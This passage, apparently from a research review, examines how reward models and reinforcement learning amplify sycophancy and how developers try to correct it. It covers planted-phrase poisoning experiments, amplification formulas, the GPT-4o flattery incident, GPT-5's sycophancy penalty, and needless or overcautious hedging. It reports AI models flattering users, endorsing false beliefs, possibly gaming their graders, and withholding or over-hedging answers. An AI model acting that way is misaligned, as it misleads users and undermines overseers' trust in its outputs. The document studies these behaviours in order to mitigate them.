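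The sycophancy prompts didn't include cases where the user is wrong about a fact. A question like whether modern art is lazy has no agreed answer, so an assistant can sympathise with the user's view without asserting anything false. Shapira and colleagues used a dataset better suited to the factual case, in which each question has a known correct answer and comes with a misleading belief.

Tests on matters of opinion and tests on matters of fact can give quite different impressions of how sycophantic a reward model is. Fein and colleagues tested a later Skywork reward model, built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model as one of the four in the earlier study. On questions it otherwise got right, it scored the user's wrong answer above the correct one 31% of the time. A near-human rate of choosing agreeable answers on matters of opinion is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will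 score correct answers above a user's false claims.

Each test conversation also had only one user turn. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that longer conversations could be especially informative about sycophancy, because a user can repeat a claim after the assistant has corrected it.

Skew also doesn't measure the size of the difference in scores. A reward model could score the flattering answer 3 points higher in half of the pairs and 0.1 points lower in the other half. Its skew would be 50%, which looks neutral, but a policy trained on its scores could gain a lot of reward by flattering users in the cases where the model favors it. Training might also reduce the lead of flattering answers from 3 points to 0.5, which is an improvement, but skew would stay the same because those answers would still score higher.

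Average scores on RewardBench barely moved after the extra training. In a combined run with negatives for length, jargon and vagueness, but not sycophancy, they fell by about 0.9%. This suggests the training did little general damage, but RewardBench would probably not detect a reward model that had begun to penalise deserved praise. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy with any of the corrected reward models, so the effect on an assistant's answers is unknown.

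### Planting a sycophantic phrase in the data

People disagree about which agreeable answers are bad, so some researchers have planted an artificial cue in the training data that they know the reward model should ignore. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to one of the two answers in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs in HelpSteer3, an open dataset of human preferences. Within those pairs, they added it to the preferred answer 30%, 50% or 70% of the time and to the rejected answer otherwise.

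Their remedy, called DIR, adds a small classifier to the reward model during training. The classifier looks at the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers and tries to tell which one has the phrase. The reward model then minimises

total loss = preference loss + λ · (estimated information about the phrase)

where λ sets the strength of the second term. The reward model can lower this term by representing the answers in a way that hides the phrase from the classifier. In principle this makes the reward model indifferent to the phrase, whereas a style negative trains it to score the phrase lower.

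Li and colleagues compared DIR with ordinary Bradley-Terry training and with InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the reward model's whole internal representation without singling out a particular cue. The results below are for the heaviest contamination, 80% of pairs. Each cell gives accuracy on unmodified pairs, then accuracy on pairs with the phrase added to the worse answer.

| Phrase in the preferred answer | Ordinary training | InfoRM | DIR |
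|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4%, 79.7% | 86.4%, 84.0% | 87.2%, 86.2% |
| 50% | 86.3%, 85.3% | 86.3%, 87.5% | 86.2%, 90.3% |
| 30% | 82.3%, 90.7% | 89.5%, 91.9% | 88.0%, 92.2% |

In the first row, where the phrase usually accompanied the better answer, the reward model with ordinary training lost 6.7 points of accuracy when the phrase appeared on the worse answer, while the one trained with DIR lost only one point. DIR had the highest accuracy on the modified pairs in eight of the nine combinations of settings. Differences of a point or two may not mean much, since the results have no error bars.

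The last row is the closest to training on style negatives, because the phrase appeared mostly in rejected answers. With ordinary training, the reward model was 90.7% accurate when the phrase marked the worse answer and 82.3% accurate when neither answer had it. A reward model that ignored the phrase would do equally well on both, so this one had apparently learned to treat it as a sign of a bad answer. DIR narrowed the gap from 8.4 points to 4.2.

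This test can't detect overcorrection. The added phrase is always on the worse answer, so the more heavily a reward model penalises the phrase, the better the result looks. A fairer test would also add it to correct answers given to users who are right. Li and colleagues also inserted the phrase whether or not the user had made a claim, so it was often out of place. The experiment therefore measures reliance on a fixed phrase more than deference to a user's beliefs.

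DIR protected less well against the phrase when it also corrected for length. With 40% of pairs contaminated and the phrase favouring the preferred answer, accuracy on the modified pairs was 82.6% with ordinary training, 88.6% when DIR targeted only the phrase, and 84.4% when it targeted both the phrase and length. Li and colleagues used their length-corrected reward models for reinforcement learning, but not the ones corrected for sycophancy.

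Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, planted the same phrase in conversations where it made sense. Each user asks a factual question and suggests an answer, and the preferred reply always gives the correct answer. In training, the phrase opened the correct reply in 80% of the cases where the user was right and the incorrect reply in 20% of the cases where the user was wrong, so it was a fairly reliable sign of a correct reply. At test time, Ng and colleagues lowered the first rate in steps from 80% to 10% and raised the second to match, until the phrase appeared mostly in incorrect replies.

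Their method, CARD, first trains an encoder that splits the representation of each conversation into a part that may depend on whether the phrase is present and a part that must be statistically independent of it. The reward model receives only the independent part. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the test settings. CRM is the method from *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which is also designed to make the scores independent of the phrase.

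| Reward model | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|
| CARD | 63% |
| CRM | 54% |
| Random scores | 49% |
| Ordinary training | 47% |

At its worst, ordinary training was no better than guessing. CARD stayed within 5 points of an "oracle", a reward model trained on the same data without the phrase. But if CARD was right 63% of the time in that setting, the oracle was right at most about 68% of the time. These were small reward models built on BERT, a language model from 2018, and they had limited ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones even without the phrase. A stronger reward model would rely less on a shortcut, so the phrase might do less damage.

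Both remedies also need a label for the unwanted feature, which is easy to assign when the feature is a fixed sentence. For real sycophancy, someone would have to decide which answers in the training data agree with the user improperly. Developers have to make the same judgment when they write style negatives.

### How few pairs can create a bias

Surprisingly little data can change a reward model's preference for a style. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed every answer containing bold text or lists. They then added pairs whose answers differed only in formatting, with the formatted one labelled better.

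| Share of added pairs | Approximate number | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 500 pairs, less than 1% of the data, raised the preference for bold text by 30 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues used about 500 sycophancy negatives without any ordinary pairs, and skew changed by about 8 points.

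Much of the difference probably comes from how the pairs were designed, because the sycophancy negatives also differed from the preferred answers in quality, and the bold-text negatives did not. Agreement also varies more in form than bold text, which looks the same every time.

The percentages are large partly because the test pairs Zhang and colleagues used also differed only in formatting, so even a tiny bonus for bold text could decide nearly all of them. A preference of 88% doesn't mean the reward model would choose a bad answer in bold over a good one without it.

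These results concern formatting, and nobody has shown that a few hundred pairs would have the same effect for flattery. But they suggest that mistakes in a small batch of style negatives could matter. If a developer labelled 500 answers with well-earned praise as worse than otherwise identical answers without it, the reward model might learn to score answers with praise much lower.

Deleting the affected data isn't a good alternative. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained bold text or lists, they lost 57% of one dataset, and accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Even after such filtering, the reward model in the first row of the table had a mild preference for bold text, which must have come from something else.

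Correcting some biases can also make others worse. Zhang and colleagues compared the reward model FsfairX with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on pairs meant to remove several known biases, but not formatting bias. The preference for an affirmative tone fell from 59.5% in the original to 30.5% in the fine-tuned version, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Giving suspect pairs less weight

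A developer can also leave the labels alone and reduce the influence of pairs that seem to teach the wrong lesson. Liu and colleagues do this in DynaCF, using their neutralised copies of the preferred answers as probes. For each pair they calculate

sensitivity = average change in the margin + μ · (share of edits that reverse the preference)

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where the margin is again the preferred answer's lead, and μ sets the extra penalty for a reversal. Suppose a flattering answer leads by 0.8 points, and its lead falls to 0.3 with the praise neutralised. The sensitivity is 0.5, so the pair has half its usual influence on training. If the edit had reduced the lead to −0.2, the sensitivity would be at least 1 and the weight would be 0.1.

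Liu and colleagues had to recalculate the weights throughout training for the weighting to help. On RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models can avoid being misled by style, a 4-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.0% with ordinary training, 73.1% with continually updated weights, and 66.4% with weights fixed before training. An untrained reward model hasn't yet learned the shortcuts that the edits are supposed to reveal, so its early sensitivities poorly predict which pairs will cause problems.

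The gain was larger on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate presentation. Accuracy there rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The improvement brought the smaller model only to the level of guessing. The method increased the resources needed for training by 12% to 13%.

DynaCF should be less likely than style negatives to overshoot, because it weakens the evidence for a style without adding evidence against it. But it can't repair a reward model that already penalises praise or caveats too heavily, since it edits only the preferred answers. It may also reduce the weight of pairs where people preferred the warmer answer for a good reason. Liu and colleagues didn't test sycophancy separately, so its effect on agreement with false beliefs is unknown.

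### Comparing answers with and without the user's opinion

Editing an answer's wording can show whether a reward model is swayed by flattering phrases. It is less useful for detecting deference, which depends on how the assistant would have answered if the user had not stated a view. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) builds the comparison between answers with and without the user's view into the reward.

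Their reward is a weighted sum of scores on 89 criteria, which they derived from Anthropic's published description of how its Claude models should behave. A language model scores each answer on each criterion. For sycophancy, it compares the answer with fresh answers to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and checks whether the substance has changed. Agreement that would have occurred without the user's opinion doesn't count as sycophancy, so in principle the penalty shouldn't fall on answers to users who are right.

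Gaebler and colleagues first fitted the weights to match how three language models ranked a collection of answers. For Google's Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so more sycophantic answers earned more reward, even though the document that guided the rankings discourages sycophancy. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. The researchers could see and change this preference because it was a single number, whereas in an ordinary reward model it could go unnoticed.

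The researchers then made the weight on sycophancy increasingly negative, selected the highest-scoring candidate answer to each training prompt and fine-tuned the language models on the selected answers. They asked each model to rate a text on a five-point scale after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training covered poems and mathematical solutions, but the effect also appeared for arguments, which they had held back for testing.

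Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained even with a large penalty. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors, because a more sycophantic answer can still win if the grader gives it a lower sycophancy score. They selected the training answers from a fixed pool of candidates, so the language models had less opportunity to exploit such errors than in reinforcement learning, where a policy keeps generating new answers and is trained to increase their scores.

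## What reinforcement learning does with a reward for agreement

Even a small reward for agreement can lead a policy to endorse most of its users' false beliefs if the optimisation is strong enough. Shapira and colleagues calculated how much agreement should change in an idealised policy and how large a penalty would keep it from rising. Evidence from trained assistants is more limited. Some developers and researchers have reduced sycophancy by penalising it in the reward or by training the policy directly, but nobody seems to have published a test of how style negatives affect a policy's answers after reinforcement learning.

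### How optimisation changes the rate of agreement

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and suppose that every possible answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it. Let s be the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β in the notation of the first section. The ideal policy described there gives each of the original answers a weight:

weight of y = e^(s · r(y))

Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues proved that

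change in agreement = Cov(A, weight) / (average weight)

where the covariance and the average are taken over the answers the policy gave before reinforcement learning. The covariance is positive when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than correcting answers, and agreement rises in exactly those cases.

The same result is easier to use in terms of odds. If a share p of the original answers agree, their total weight is p times their average weight, and the total for the correcting answers is 1 − p times theirs. Therefore

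new odds of agreement = old odds × (average weight of agreeing answers) / (average weight of correcting answers)

Suppose the policy agrees 30% of the time at first, every agreeing answer scores 0.5 and every correcting answer scores 0. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and optimisation multiplies them by e^(0.5s), where s is the optimisation strength. At strength 1 the odds become 0.71, which is an agreement rate of 41%. The table also shows the result with the scores swapped.

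| Strength | Agreement scores 0.5 higher | Agreement scores 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 0.5 means raters would choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. So a mild preference among raters can produce a policy that agrees 75% of the time.

The final rate of agreement also depends on the starting rate. With the same lead and a strength of 4, a policy that agreed only 2% of the time would end up agreeing 13% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that there is almost no amplification when the original policy is confident in the correct answer regardless of the user's view. However, Yao and colleagues found that when a user objected and named an alternative, most post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers almost as often as low-confidence ones. The formula should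 therefore use the rate at which the policy agrees when the prompt includes the user's claim or objection.

When optimisation is weak, the weight e^(s · r) is close to 1 + s · r, and the result simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ s · p · (1 − p) · (reward gap)

The reward gap is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. Under weak optimisation, agreement will rise if the gap is positive and fall if it is negative.

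### Why the average gap can mislead

Strong optimisation depends less on average scores and more on the highest ones, because an answer's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Shapira and colleagues give an example where every agreeing answer scores 1, while correcting answers nearly always score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Agreeing answers have the higher average, so weak optimisation increases agreement. Under strong optimisation, the rare high-scoring corrections get most of the weight, and agreement falls.

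In the table below, 1% of the correcting answers score 5, and the policy again starts at 30% agreement. The last column swaps the two groups, so that every correcting answer scores 1 and 1% of the agreeing answers score 5.

| Strength | A few excellent corrections | A few very high-scoring agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 2 | 1% | 93% |

In the last column, the policy agrees nearly all the time at strength 2 because it has concentrated on the few agreeing answers that the reward model scores far too highly. This is the most worrying case for a developer because the reward gap of −0.95 looks safe and moderate optimisation reduces agreement.

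These figures describe an ideal policy that can find every answer, however rare. The high-scoring agreeing answers make up 0.3% of the original policy's output, so 32 samples would include at least one about 9% of the time. A short training run might never produce one, but a longer run is more likely to because the policy keeps generating new answers.

The average can also mislead when a few agreeing answers score very low, and style negatives could easily produce this pattern. Shapira and colleagues proved that when the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices, the reward gap equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. They also showed that the gap can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are ordinary and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude and win only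 2% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but the log-odds are +0.41 for the ordinary answers and −3.89 for the crude ones, so the average is slightly below zero.

Optimisation at strength 4 would nonetheless raise agreement from 30% to 66%, since the policy can avoid the crude answers and keep the ordinary ones. A developer who trained a reward model on exaggerated negatives might therefore see the average gap disappear and still get a more sycophantic policy. This follows from the formula, and no experiment has tested it with style negatives.

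### The smallest penalty that prevents a rise

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of an answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−sλ). To keep the odds of agreement where they started, the two average weights must be equal:

e^(−sλ) · (average weight of agreeing answers) = (average weight of correcting answers)

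Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/s) · log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of correcting answers)

If the result is negative, agreement would not rise even without a penalty, so none is needed. In the example with constant scores, the ratio of the weights is e^(0.5s), so λ is 0.5 at every strength. A penalty of 0.3 would leave a lead of 0.2, and agreement would still rise to 49% at strength 4.

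Of all the policies that agree no more often than the original, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that the uncorrected reward would have given. It scales the probabilities of all agreeing answers by the same factor, so a clear agreeing answer keeps its advantage over a muddled one. The relative probabilities of the corrections don't change. But the penalty only stops agreement from rising. A policy that endorsed 30% of false beliefs before reinforcement learning would still endorse 30% afterwards, and a developer who wanted a lower rate would need a larger penalty.

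When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the strength of optimisation. For the last column of the previous table, it is zero at strengths 0.5 and 1 but about 1.7 at strength 2. A penalty chosen in a short trial run could therefore be much too small for the full run.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief, which keeps the average rate of agreement from rising. Agreement could still increase on some prompts if it fell on others.

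Either version requires detecting agreement and knowing that the belief is false. Users often imply their views, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from a soft endorsement. Optimisation makes detection errors more harmful. If the detector in the constant-score example missed a fifth of agreeing answers, a penalty of 0.5 would still let agreement rise to 49% at strength 4, and about two-thirds of the agreeing answers would then be ones it misses.

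### How often reward models favour the agreeing answer

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a positive gap is with the question-answering part of SycophancyEval, a set of tests that Sharma and colleagues built from factual benchmarks. In some prompts the user suggests an answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"), and in others the user challenges the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a language model to support the user's stance, and 64 correcting answers by instructing it to put accuracy first. They then scored the answers with three public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences.

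The reward gap was positive on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply. On the other 60% to 70%, weak optimisation should therefore reduce agreement with the user. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training increased sycophancy in some comparisons but not in others.

The measured gaps may partly reflect style. Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment, and an instruction to support the user probably produces a more encouraging and assertive answer than one to check the facts. A few prompts also contain no false belief. In one printed example, the user asks the assistant for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

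They then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts what happens under best-of-N. For this method the covariance formula is exact, with a different weight:

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N − 1))

Here U is the share of the original policy's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank, not on how far apart their scores are. For example, if every agreeing answer scored just 0.01 above every correction, best-of-4 would choose an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the four samples agreed. If 30% of the original policy's answers agreed, best-of-4 would raise that share to 76%, while reinforcement learning at strength 4 would raise it only to 31%. Best-of-N can therefore exaggerate the effect of a tiny but consistent preference.

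Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap and took fresh samples from a different language model. As N increased, agreement rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. This was likely, because they used the same reward model to split the prompts and choose the answers. Still, the result shows that a gap measured on instructed answers carries over to answers written without such instructions, which is useful for checking a reward model before training with it. They also compared one public model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards.

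They didn't train a policy with their proposed penalty. They think reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector. They consider it harder to determine whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would, and they leave that question to future work.

### Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward

An early experiment with a direct penalty comes from Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise when a reward model was scoring a sycophantic answer. The corrected reward was

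corrected reward = original reward − λ · (sycophancy score)

They chose λ so that, across different answers about the same poem, the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward.

The researchers measured sycophancy by asking a language model for feedback on 300 poems. The user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. For each stated opinion, GPT-4 judged how often the feedback was more positive than the feedback given without an opinion. The sycophancy score was the difference between these two rates, so a model that ignored the user's opinion would score about zero. Best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, increased the score when it used the original reward model and reduced it when it used the corrected reward.

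This experiment used a direct penalty without rewritten negatives and did not train a policy. The probe still needed labelled examples of sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers, much as a developer needs labels to build negatives. Shapira and colleagues cite the result as empirical support for their single penalty, but the experiment only loosely matches their proposal, because whether a poem is good is a matter of taste and the probe's penalty applied to every answer, not only to those that endorsed a false belief. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off with feedback quality for later work.

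### The GPT-4o update and the reward that followed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment of the update. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift.

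The theory above explains how this could happen without any single reward signal getting worse. When a developer adds up several rewards, the reward gap of the total is the weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose the primary reward has a gap of −0.4 and user ratings have a gap of +0.8. With 10% of the weight on user ratings, the total gap is −0.28, and agreement falls from 30% to 12% at strength 4. With half of the weight on them, the total gap is +0.2 and agreement rises to 49%. Agreement rises whenever user ratings have more than a third of the weight. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI didn't publish its weights or any tests of the individual changes.

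User ratings such as thumbs-ups may also be especially biased toward agreement, because users are rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more in this situation, since someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Nobody has tested the conjecture directly, but if it is true, it would be a reason to use independent raters for at least part of the preference data.

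OpenAI's tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, and it released the update. A developer who uses users' approval to check for sycophancy is relying on the same preferences that may have caused it.

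In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change both its training methods and its system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. For its next main model it worked on the training, noting in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts have a more limited effect. It scored answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and used the scores as a reward signal, penalizing sycophancy directly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI doesn't mention rewritten negatives.

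On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5, and 0.040 for gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before answering. In early tests with real traffic, gpt-5-main gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

These reductions are large, and the figures from real traffic make it unlikely that they come only from the choice of test conversations. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the penalty. If OpenAI used a similar grader for training and testing, some of the measured improvement could also come from GPT-5 learning to satisfy that grader without becoming less sycophantic. The published results don't show whether GPT-5 also became less willing to agree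 with users who were right.

### Rubrics with an item for sycophancy

Gaebler and colleagues used a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A rubric could include an item that deducts points for unearned praise, but there is little evidence on how such an item performs in reinforcement learning, which they didn't use.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which about 90% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a particular medical fact. Reinforcement learning raised the share of these criteria that the policy met from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the policy got worse at meeting criteria that reward leaving something out. Avoiding praise also means leaving something out, so a rubric item for it could have little effect if most of the points come from adding material, although the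 case didn't involve praise.

### Training the policy without correcting a reward model

Researchers can also work on the policy directly. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this research to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models. For sycophancy, they tested each method on Qwen3.5-2B, with about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

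Nearly all (98%) of the methods they proposed for sycophancy trained the model to imitate its own non-sycophantic answers. For example, a model can answer a question that leaves out the user's opinion, then learn to give the same answer when the opinion is included. This training uses no corrected reward or negative examples, since it includes only answers the model should give.

One method the agents wrote up does use negative examples. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss directly to the policy and needs no separate reward model. The model answers a question, and a scripted user replies, "Are you sure? I think it is ...". The same model then writes two replies under different instructions, one that keeps to its answer and one that gives in. Training makes the first reply more likely relative to the second. The agents argue that imitation alone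 gives the model examples to copy but never lowers its probability of giving in.

A human researcher who contributed a method against deception to the same project, however, avoided negative examples because preference training on small sets of pairs has sometimes moved behaviour in the wrong direction. DPO rewards only the difference between the probabilities of the two replies, so training can succeed while making both less likely, and the model may then say something else entirely. Chen and colleagues include the DPO method as an example of how the agents documented their ideas and don't report its results separately.

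The agents' leading methods improved on the untrained model across the ten failures studied, including sycophancy, on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The sycophancy benchmark was a test of false assumptions over several turns of conversation. In a set of comparison runs, the methods closed only 17% to 29% of the gap between the untrained model's scores and perfect scores.

Gains on sycophancy benchmarks may not carry over to longer conversations. In another run, Chen and colleagues required the agents to propose more novel methods, and the winning method did better on the benchmarks. But in longer conversations run by Petri, a tool in which one language model probes another for bad behaviour, the model trained with that method was barely less sycophantic than the untrained model. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning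 on other tasks. If a later reward model favoured agreement, the formula above gives good reason to expect some of the sycophancy to return.

Preference training can also create sycophancy that is hard to trace to individual pairs. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied a case in which sycophancy emerged during DPO from the preference data as a whole. They added a term to the loss:

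total loss = preference loss + λ · (average squared reliance on sycophancy)

Reliance here means how much the model's preference between two answers changes when the researchers vary its internal representation of sycophancy. The model can still represent that an answer is sycophantic, but it is penalized for preferring the answer on that basis. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, this penalty reduced sycophancy without any change to the preference data and preserved general abilities. Approaches that changed only the data or the loss failed.

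This method directly penalizes the reason for a preference rather than the answer. The other approaches failed, and style negatives might fail too because they also work by changing the data. But style negatives include explicit comparisons in which the agreeing answer is rejected, so they might work where other changes to the data don't.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to train a reward model on style negatives, use it for reinforcement learning and then measure the policy's sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues stopped at the reward model, while Kim and colleagues went on to train a policy but studied length instead of sycophancy.

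The nearest match is the planted-phrase experiment in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, which then trained policies for two epochs with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged the results of three runs. However, the planted phrase appeared mostly in preferred answers, whereas a style negative would put it in rejected ones. The experiment's remedy also didn't teach the reward model to score the phrase lower.

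Existing measurements of reward models can't supply what's missing. Skew doesn't measure the size of a preference, and the average reward gap can hide a few extreme scores.

A developer could get a better forecast before a full training run. For each prompt with a false belief, they would sample agreeing and correcting answers, as Shapira and colleagues did, and score them with the reward model before and after it is trained on the negatives. They would then compare the average weights of the two groups at the planned strength of optimisation. If agreeing answers still had the higher average weight after the reward model was trained, the negatives would not be enough to stop agreement from rising. The forecast would become less reliable as the policy trained, because the policy would start to write answers unlike those in the sample, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison during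 training with the policy's latest answers.

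## Needless caveats and necessary ones

A reward model should always give a low score to agreement with a false belief, but the right score for a caveat depends on the rest of the answer. For example, "probably" belongs in an uncertain forecast but not in a statement of plain fact. A developer who wants to penalise needless caveats therefore has to separate them from necessary ones. If the reward model already favours confident answers, the developer may instead need to train it to score necessary caveats higher.

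### Four kinds of cautious sentence

Suppose a tenant whose heating has been broken for two months asks whether she can stop paying rent. The answer could contain any of these sentences:

| Kind | Example | What it gives the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated uncertainty | "A court would probably accept the broken heating as a defence." | How far to rely on the claim |
| Relevant warning | "Pay the rent into an escrow account, because your landlord may be able to evict you if you just keep it." | A risk she can avoid |
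| Boilerplate | "I am not a lawyer, and this is not legal advice." | Nothing specific to her question |
| Vagueness | "Tenants have various rights, and many factors affect the outcome." | No claim that could turn out wrong |

A rewriter told to remove hedging might delete the first three sentences, including the two that help her, and keep the fourth. An answer can also be vague without any hedging words. Bharadwaj and colleagues define vagueness as making many non-specific claims instead of a few specific ones. In their example, the vague answer says that exercise "supports health" and "enhances well-being", while the specific one mentions visceral fat and diabetes risk. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain in Leeds tomorrow is hedged but specific, and a record of such forecasts would show whether they were any good. We can therefore learn little about hedging from the researchers' success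 in reducing reward models' preference for vague answers.

Boilerplate caveats are uninformative because they never vary. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) explains this by distinguishing calibration from discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But it has no discrimination, because its stated confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones.

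### When a hedge improves a forecast

The Brier loss measures the quality of a stated probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a claim that is right with probability p, stating probability q gives

expected loss = p · (1 − q)² + (1 − p) · q² = p · (1 − p) + (q − p)²

| Stated confidence | Claim right 70% of the time | Claim right 99% of the time |
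|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For the first claim, stating certainty has an expected loss of 0.30, and stating an honest 70% lowers it to 0.21. Even stating 50%, which exaggerates the doubt, has a lower expected loss than certainty. For the second claim, stating 70% has about nine times the expected loss of stating certainty.

Suppose the reward is the negative of this loss, minus a fixed penalty for any hedge. Before the penalty, stating the true probability p scores only (1 − p)² higher on average than stating certainty. A penalty of 0.04 therefore gives certainty the higher reward for every claim that is more than 80% likely to be right. A penalty of 0.10 also does so for the claim that is right 70% of the time, even though certainty is the worse forecast.

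Users are unlikely to doubt an answer that leaves out a necessary caveat. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply. The participants relied on the AI nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened plainly, with words such as "The answer is", about as often as when it expressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

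Overconfidence also had a longer-lasting effect than excessive hedging. In a version of the task with feedback after each question, one group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and another saw five hedged right answers. On later questions, where the hedges were reliable again, the first group averaged 86% and the second 98%. Each group had only 25 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

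An assistant that avoided hedging by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a typical ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### Which way reward models lean

Some training signals encourage too much caution. OpenAI's instructions to reward humility may have taught InstructGPT to hedge, and penalties for errors can have a similar effect. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, warns that strict penalties for false statements can encourage overly conservative answers, such as short ones that risk little. The model's developers therefore apply the full penalty only when the answer does well enough on the medical task.

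Most direct measurements of reward models, however, show a bias towards confidence. Zhou and colleagues scored short replies about capital cities with an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements averaged 4.03 points, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The human preference data behind that reward model showed a much smaller difference, with expressions of doubt in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of preferred ones. The reward model may therefore have amplified a weak tendency in the data, although a plain answer is often best for a question about a capital city.

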